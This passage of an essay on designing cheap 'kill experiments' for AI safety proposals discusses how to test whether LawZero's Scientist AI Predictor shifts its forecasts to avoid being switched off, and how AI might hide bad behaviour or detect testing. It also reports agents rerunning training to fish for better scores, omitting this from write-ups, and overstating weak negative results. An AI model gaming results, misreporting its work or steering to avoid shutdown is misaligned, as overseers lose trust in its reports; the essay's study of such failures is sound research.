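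Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements made with strong confidence. Without that filter, agreement after discussion was 49 per cent, no better than before. The 68 per cent comes from just 65 of the 353 comparisons, so experienced researchers agree fairly well only in the minority of cases where they are sure.

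For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal in 77 per cent of these pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60 per cent, and most of the others were close to chance. Reversing the order of two proposals could shift some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

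These percentages measure only agreement, since nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work. A panel could agree about a design like capsule networks and still be wrong. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 experts predicted real results by choosing which of two research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9 per cent of the time, and a language model trained for the task, with access to related papers, was right 64.4 per cent.

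*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds that newer models have good intuition about which training recipe will work best, though it is sometimes worse than a person's. Their intuition also barely responds to the properties of the dataset, which is a serious weakness if a change of dataset can reverse the result, as it did for the learning rules. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets a model a research task and records how much computing time it needs to match the score of a human expert, but nobody has such a score for whether a new design will make future systems safer.

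Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, studied something very close to kill experiments. Six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments in sets of five, each with a threshold fixed in advance. The models predicted the outcomes and ranked the experiments by how much they were worth pursuing. Other AI agents then attempted all 415. In 38 per cent of sets, the model's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well. The auditors were AI models too, so the study cannot show how people would have ranked the experiments.

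Four experiments tested the same idea about prediction errors, and every reviewer thought each result supported it. Yet only three passed, because their threshold was 5 percentage points and the fourth experiment's was 8. The threshold in a kill rule needs a reason, such as the smallest effect that would justify the next stage of the project.

Proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 when one agent proposed them and $24 when a team did. At $3 to $5 each, running all five makes more sense than arguing about their order. Judgement matters more when a test takes weeks of an expert's time, as an adaptive attack can.

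It also matters for questions that no experiment can answer. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and found that 21 per cent of the disagreements were about how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility. Another 17 per cent arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. The largest group, 23 per cent, came from different expectations about facts that a small test can often settle, such as whether a technique would work in new situations.

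### Choosing experiments at random

All eight criteria assume that researchers should aim an experiment at a particular claim. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of scientists and found that aiming experiments this way made their theories worse. The simulated scientists studied data points that formed clusters in 20 or 100 dimensions. At each step, a scientist chose a value on one dimension, observed the values on the others and updated its theory, a small autoencoder that summarised the data. Some groups collected new data near points their theories explained well, some near points their theories explained badly or disagreed about, and some at random.

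Across about 9,000 simulations, random choice produced the most accurate theories. The groups guided by theory appeared to do better because their theories fitted their own data closely, but the data they had collected was narrow and easy to summarise. Starting them with good theories did not help.

*An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that Dubova co-wrote, tested several strategies on four established models of human thinking. Searching for the current theory's worst errors did better than random choice on one model, which describes how people choose between gambles, and worse on the other three. Choosing the conditions where two theories disagreed most, the nearest equivalent to Platt's method, did worse than random choice on all four.

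These results matter to anyone who wants to describe a whole field of phenomena. A kill experiment only tests whether one claim about one design is true, so a narrow range of data does less harm. The simulated "falsification" also differed from Popper's, since it meant collecting data near a known weak spot and involved no risky prediction whose failure would refute the theory. Random choice is also especially poor at finding rare failures, as Carlini and colleagues pointed out.

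Choosing experiments at random also requires some theory, because somebody must first decide what the possible experiments are, as the blogger Jessica points out in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022). Dubova replied under the post that perfectly neutral experiments are probably impossible, but asked whether perfect falsification is any more achievable. In Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova says it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that scientists need more such experiments, because AI agents can now produce plausible positive findings in bulk.

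The objection is more convincing when it concerns the inputs to a test. In a comment on Jessica's post, a reader recalls a dispute over whether people play games as the theory of Nash equilibrium predicts. Supporters and sceptics each kept getting results that fit their view because they picked games that suited it. This led to the idea of testing the theory on randomly selected games.

In two of the seven cases, the test inputs varied too little. In the main burglar tests, Bob always wants the valuable object. In one search for circuits, every sentence had one male and one female name, so the search could not distinguish between two rules for choosing a pronoun. Drawing Bob's wishes and the names at random would have addressed both problems, even if nobody had suspected them. Researchers can choose the claim and the comparison deliberately, then draw the inputs at random from a range stated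 beforehand. Attacks are the exception, because the tester is looking for the worst input.

### Tests on weak systems

Every test in the table used a system too weak to defeat human oversight. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such tests cannot show that a far more capable system is safe. People can safely test an AI only if it has no realistic chance of taking over, but the AI that most needs to be safe would have that chance. The essay compares this to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to learn how he would behave as the real dictator of a country. Researchers could trick a weaker AI into believing it could seize power, but they would learn only about AIs that fall for the trick.

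Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes four ways in which a good test result can mislead. The AI may have learned to hide its bad behaviour, or it may behave well only while people have power over it. It may not yet have the abilities that would make it dangerous. Or it may be safe and as capable as a person, while later systems are so much more capable than people that nothing learned from it applies to them.

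Self-other overlap is more vulnerable to these problems than the other proposals, because its main evidence is what models say to Bob. Evidence from inside a network, as in the work on circuits, is harder to fake. Cold Takes says that an AI might arrange its internal workings to mislead people, but that this would be much harder than behaving deceptively.

A short calculation shows why a pass on a weak system can prove less than a failure. Suppose that one proposal in ten would work in a highly capable system, and that 90 per cent of those would pass a test on a weak one. Suppose also that half of the useless proposals would pass, because a weak system puts little strain on them. If $W$ means that the proposal works in the capable system, then

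$$P(W \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.17, \qquad P(W \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.02$$

A pass raises the chance that the proposal works from 10 to 17 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 2 per cent. The inputs are invented, but a failure is stronger evidence than a pass whenever a test on weak systems lets many useless proposals through and stops few good ones. This no longer holds if the mechanism needs abilities that weak systems lack. For example, a method for preventing deception may pass or fail on a model that is unable to deceive, but neither result would be much evidence about whether the method works.

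This objection makes a pass weaker evidence, but the test is still worth running. *A Closer Look at Before and After* accepts that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt if they have a solid understanding of what they are building. That favours tests of the mechanism over tests of behaviour. Researchers who know why a safeguard works can ask whether the same reason would hold in a stronger system, which they can't do if they know only that a model has stopped deceiving Bob.

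## Designing a kill experiment for an undecided proposal

A fairer test of the criteria is a proposal whose outcome nobody knows yet, such as Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio conceived and his organisation LawZero is developing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would explain the world and predict events but have no goals of its own. It would help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

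### How Scientist AI would work

AI companies increasingly build agents, which plan and act on their own. Bengio and his co-authors fear that agents pick up unwanted goals, such as self-preservation, during training. Models that learn from human text may imitate human drives, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs for their effects on people. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). It proposes keeping the intelligence and limiting the other two.

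The central component is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with a probability of 0.05.

Before training, a program rewrites the text to separate facts from claims, a step called contextualisation. It records most text as something a particular source said, so the record is true even if the claim is false, as when Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. It keeps a separate form for direct measurements, computed results and proofs. The Predictor then has to estimate from all the evidence whether each claim is true. If the internet filled up with statements that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat them, whereas the Predictor should only learn more about the people who make them. A second component,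 the Explainer, suggests hypotheses that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

Training also has to be consequence-invariant, meaning it never uses the effects of releasing a prediction. If training rewarded forecasts that came true after people had read them, a Predictor could learn to influence events so that its forecasts came true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts defeat and then loses on purpose to make the forecast correct. To prevent such behavior, the Predictor learns only from a fixed dataset, and later events can enter only as data for a future training run.

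The Predictor also serves as its own guardrail. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor's answer is 55 per cent. Before releasing it, the system estimates the probability of a harm $H$ that the designers have specified, with and without the release. It withholds the answer if

$$\text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha, \qquad \text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

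Here $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate and $\alpha$ is a limit the designers choose. In LawZero's example, the chance of harm after release is 30 per cent. If the chance without release were 1 per cent, the difference would be about 3.7.

### The safety argument

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They define this as one that raises the risk of the specified harm above a set limit even behind the guardrail. Their main theorem is

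$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is defined by grouping all possible Predictors by their training loss. When the weights are random, some share of each group is dangerous, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest of these shares. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. If one Predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such Predictors at most a thousand times more common, the bound would be one in a thousand.

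The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that both numbers are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 risky turns with each of 100 users before serious harm occurred. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

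They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a network that had learned a single harmful goal could make all ten thousand errors for the same reason, so the true share might be vastly larger. They reply that such networks would still be rare among those with the same loss, and that training gives no direct signal towards them. The disagreement is therefore about what training produces when the loss does not directly reward learning a goal.

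Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number in practice, and that experiments can refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small but cannot certify it. LawZero is less careful in its blog post, where it states that training "does not produce a schemer". A bound of unknown size cannot support that claim. The argument also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built on top of the Predictor.

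These publications contain arguments and theorems, but no experiments on a trained Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scale.

### A simulated factory

Scientist AI depends on the assumption that a Predictor trained this way stays free of goal-directed behaviour as it grows more capable. If it does not, the Predictor is no more trustworthy as a guardrail than an ordinary language model. Labelling real documents could also be too hard, but engineers might solve that without changing the basic idea.

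In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues predict that Scientist AI should become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the network closer to it. If they are right, any sign of a goal should be absent or shrink as the network grows, which a kill experiment can test.

The formal definition of consequence invariance suggests measuring whether a Predictor's answers match before and after swapping two futures that were equally likely beforehand. If the Predictor is consequence-invariant, they will match. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down at random, where the published forecast influences each move. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, which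 is its own mirror image, so the definition does not exclude every goal.

They call the definition a specification rather than a practical test, because a tester would have to find two futures that really are interchangeable. In a simulated world, the tester can create two such futures.

Short written records describe an imaginary factory where each machine is either sound or faulty. One record in twenty includes a direct measurement. The others contain only statements by inspectors, some of whom earn more if the machine passes and bias their reports in its favour. The Predictor must give the probability that a given machine is faulty. Each record also includes a rule chosen by a fair coin. Under the "high" rule, the operators keep the Predictor running if its answer is above 50 per cent and switch it off otherwise. Under the "low" rule, they do the reverse.

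The coin has nothing to do with the machine, whose condition is settled before anyone asks. An honest Predictor therefore gives the same answer under both rules, and the tester can measure the average difference over $n$ pairs of records:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Q(y_i \mid x_i^{\text{high}}) - Q(y_i \mid x_i^{\text{low}})\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the statement that machine $i$ is faulty, and the two versions of record $x_i$ differ only in the rule. Scattered errors mostly cancel in this average, while a consistent preference for staying on makes it positive. The model might also be reacting to the wording, so the tester repeats the measurement with a rule that only decides whether a lamp turns red or green. The corrected shift is the difference between the two averages.

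The simulation labels every fact and claim correctly, which no program for real documents will do. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* recommends prototyping with a "cheating" version of a difficult component like this, because it shows how well the whole system could work at best. If the Predictor steers even with perfect labels, a better labelling program will not stop it from steering.

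Training has to start from random weights, as LawZero intends. Fine-tuning an existing language model would take less computation, but that model would already have learned to imitate people, which could itself cause a failure.

### The test plan

The costs are rough estimates.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The corrected shift stays within 5 percentage points of zero and does not grow as models go from 20 to 90 to 400 million weights. |
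| Baseline | The same network learns from the same records by ordinary next-word prediction, without labels for facts and claims. It gets as many tuning trials. |
| Positive control | Researchers give 20 finished Predictors extra training that rewards staying switched on, until their answers to practice questions shift by about 10 points. The test has to flag at least 18 of them. |
| Sample size | 60 Predictors with 400 million weights, 20 at each smaller size and 20 baseline models of the largest size. Each answers 1,000 pairs of questions about being switched off and 1,000 about the lamp. |
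| Outside search | Someone from another team spends five days with practice models, looking for other rewards or threats that shift the answers. Any that work join the test before the final training runs begin. |
| Budget | $40,000, of which $10,000 is for computing and $30,000 for six weeks of a researcher's time. |
| Kill rule | Stop if at least 6 of the 60 largest Predictors exceed 5 points and failures are no rarer than at the smaller sizes. Continue if none does. After any other result, the team has two weeks to find the cause and confirm a repair on 60 new models. |
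| Invalid result | The test misses the positive control, or fewer than half of the baseline models exceed 5 points. |
| Scope | A stop ends the claim that fixed data and labelled sources are enough to prevent goals. It does not end work on other guardrails or on well-calibrated predictions. A pass justifies only a test in a richer world. |

The 5-point threshold comes from the Predictor's intended use. If a guardrail blocks actions with a risk above 10 per cent, a 5-point shift can decide whether a borderline action goes ahead. A shift that large is also unlikely to arise by chance. If the answers within a pair typically differ by 20 points in either direction, the standard error is about 0.6 points for the average over 1,000 pairs and about 0.9 points for the corrected shift.

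The test is informative only if the baseline models fail. They learn from records full of self-interested statements, so they should tend to answer as an inspector with a stake in the outcome would. If they don't, training on these records doesn't favour such answers, and the Predictor's avoiding them is no evidence for the method.

The condition about size keeps the proposal from being stopped unfairly. A very small network may confuse facts with claims only because it lacks capacity. If so, the failures should become rarer as the networks grow, and the plan then calls for a diagnosis rather than a stop.

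A larger Predictor might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. In a study on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal representation of a sentence in language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The models could identify which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods use similar disturbances, so the study discusses whether models could learn to detect when they are in training. The factory test uses much smaller models, so it cannot show how a more capable one would respond to such a signal.

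### What sixty clean runs can show

Suppose that a fraction $f$ of all training runs produces a Predictor that steers. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-f)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

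The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-f)$ is close to $-f$ when $f$ is small. With few trials the shortcut overstates the limit.

| Trials without a failure | Shortcut, 3/n | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

The theorem is about how often training produces a dangerous Predictor, so each trained model counts as one trial. Asking one model a thousand questions reveals a lot about that model but very little about what another seed would produce. Someone who trained five models and counted 5,000 clean answers as trials could claim a failure rate below 0.06 per cent, but five models only support a claim that the rate is below 45 per cent.

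Even if none of sixty training runs produced a Predictor that steers, the true rate could still be one in twenty, which is far too high for a safeguard. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require training three million models. But sixty runs are enough to detect a high failure rate. If a fifth of all training runs produced a Predictor that steers, the chance of seeing fewer than six in sixty would be about 1 per cent. If only one run in fifty did, the chance of seeing six or more would be about 0.1 per cent.

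### When a test is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that a proposal works, $C$ the cost of the main project and $V$ the value of success. The test costs $c$ and has a false kill rate of $a$ and a false pass rate of $b$. Going straight ahead yields $pV - C$ on average. Testing first yields

$$p(1-a)(V-C) - (1-p)\,b\,C - c$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the condition for running the test:

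$$(1-p)(1-b)\,C \;-\; p\,a\,(V-C) \;>\; c$$

The first term is the money saved by stopping useless projects, and the second is the value lost by stopping good ones. Suppose a unit is $10,000, the project costs 100 units, and success is worth 1,500. One proposal in ten works, and the test costs 4 units, like the factory test. With a false kill rate of 10 per cent and a false pass rate of 30 per cent, the test saves 63 units on average and loses 14, which leaves a gain of 45 after the cost of the test.

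| False kill rate | False pass rate | Net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 45 |
| 50% | 30% | −11 |
| 10% | 80% | 0 |
| 5% | 80% | 7 |

A test that stops half of all working proposals is worse than no test, even if it catches 70 per cent of the useless ones. At that catch rate, the test breaks even when it stops about 42 per cent of working proposals.

The factory test probably has a high false pass rate, because a small network in a simple world may never develop a goal even if a large one would. If that rate is 80 per cent, the test is worth running only if it stops at most one in ten working proposals. The plan therefore lets the team diagnose a doubtful failure.

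The condition compares testing with going ahead untested, which is the right comparison only if going ahead would be worthwhile. If success were worth 500 units, the project would lose 50 units on average, and a funder without a test should drop it. With the first pair of error rates, testing would still be worth 5 units more than dropping the project.

The calculation also assumes that a useless safeguard wastes only the project's cost. If developers then trusted it and lost a further 100 units, the first term would double and the gain would rise from 45 to 108. All these inputs are guesses, but writing them down shows which one the decision depends on.

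### Ordering the tests

A project usually depends on several things that could fail. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* recommends starting with whichever yields the most information per unit of time, while most people start with the easiest or the hardest.

Suppose that Scientist AI needs small Predictors to be able to separate facts from claims, and also needs a program that labels real documents. Checking the Predictors takes one week and has a 30 per cent chance of ending the project. Building the program takes eight weeks and has a 60 per cent chance of ending it. If the team checks the Predictors first, it needs the other eight weeks only 70 per cent of the time:

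$$1 + 0.7 \times 8 = 6.6 \text{ weeks}, \qquad \text{against} \qquad 8 + 0.4 \times 1 = 8.4 \text{ weeks}$$

in the reverse order. The labelling program is the likelier failure, but the team would take much longer to discover it. When a team learns the outcome only at the end of each task, the best order follows the probability of failure divided by the time required, here 0.3 per week for the check and 0.075 for the program.

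Failures often show up partway through, and the essay gives a second rule for that case. If a task takes time $T$, succeeds with probability $q$ and is equally likely to hit a fatal problem at any moment, then $q = e^{-\lambda T}$, so the failure rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln q}{T}$$

Tasks with the highest $\lambda$ go first. The two rules can disagree, as in the essay's example of a 30-minute task with a 90 per cent chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40 per cent chance. The easy task should go first if failures appear only at the end, and the hard one if they can appear at any time. The gap is small in both cases, so the order usually matters little when the rules disagree.

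A team can often do even better by getting a little evidence about every task before finishing any of them. For example, two people could each label the same 200 real documents in a couple of days. If they often disagreed about what counts as a fact and what counts as a claim, the team would know that the eight-week program had no clear target.

### Failures that are hard to interpret

Many researchers distrust negative results in deep learning because a bug or poor tuning can make a good idea fail. On this view, a kill rule only makes the decision look precise when it still depends on judgement.

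The factory test addresses part of this objection. Because the researchers wrote the rules of the simulated world, they can calculate the correct probability for every question and check whether a Predictor has learned the task. A Predictor that gets ordinary questions wrong has a training problem, whereas the test is meant to detect one that answers them accurately but changes its predictions in response to the threat of being switched off.

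Some failures will still be ambiguous. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recommends limiting an early project to about two weeks and then moving on by default. The limit does not explain a failure, but it caps the time a team can lose to one and means the team needs a reason to continue.

A two-week limit suits small studies of existing models better than a proposal for a new kind of training. Applying it strictly to all of Scientist AI would almost certainly produce a false kill, so the plan applies it only to repairs after a doubtful result. That gives supporters a fair chance to find a bug, and the 60 new models prevent them from adjusting the method until the original models happen to pass.

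### AI agents as experimenters

Staff time makes up three-quarters of the plan's budget, and AI agents could do much of the staff's work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The baseline for each of the eight tasks was the best attempt by a human expert, from a pool of 24.

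Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the expert with less than half the computing time. It was 2.3 times as efficient (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. Efficiency at the frontier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final result has doubled about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which favours AI.

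Agents have done worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of AI usage for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, left more than half of the AI budget unspent, and presented weak negative results as real findings. A kill experiment run this way would stop many good ideas. The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. However, a second model running in different software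 repeated nearly all the same mistakes.

Agents can also make a failed idea look successful. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up omitted them.

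A newer model, Fable 5.1, probably learned the human method from its training data and tried to rebuild it. It gave up after several negative experiments even though the method works, which makes this a clear false kill by an AI agent.

The break-even formula shows how much such errors matter. If agents cut the plan's staff cost to a thirtieth, the whole test would cost about $11,000 instead of $40,000, saving about 3 units. In the main example, raising the false kill rate from 10 to 20 per cent would lose 14 units, and raising the false pass rate from 30 to 40 per cent would lose 9. Cheaper tests therefore lose more than they save if they make either error even moderately more common. They help most with ideas that nobody would otherwise test.

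The factory test suits agents better than open-ended research does, because people have already chosen the question, the comparison and the threshold, and the remaining work is mostly engineering. A fixed script should choose the seeds and record every run, including crashes, so that an agent cannot redo bad runs unnoticed. The agents should never see the final questions, much as Jaffe and Sherburn hid the test scores from the models that designed the experiments. A person should apply the kill rule to the recorded scores before reading the agent's account of them.
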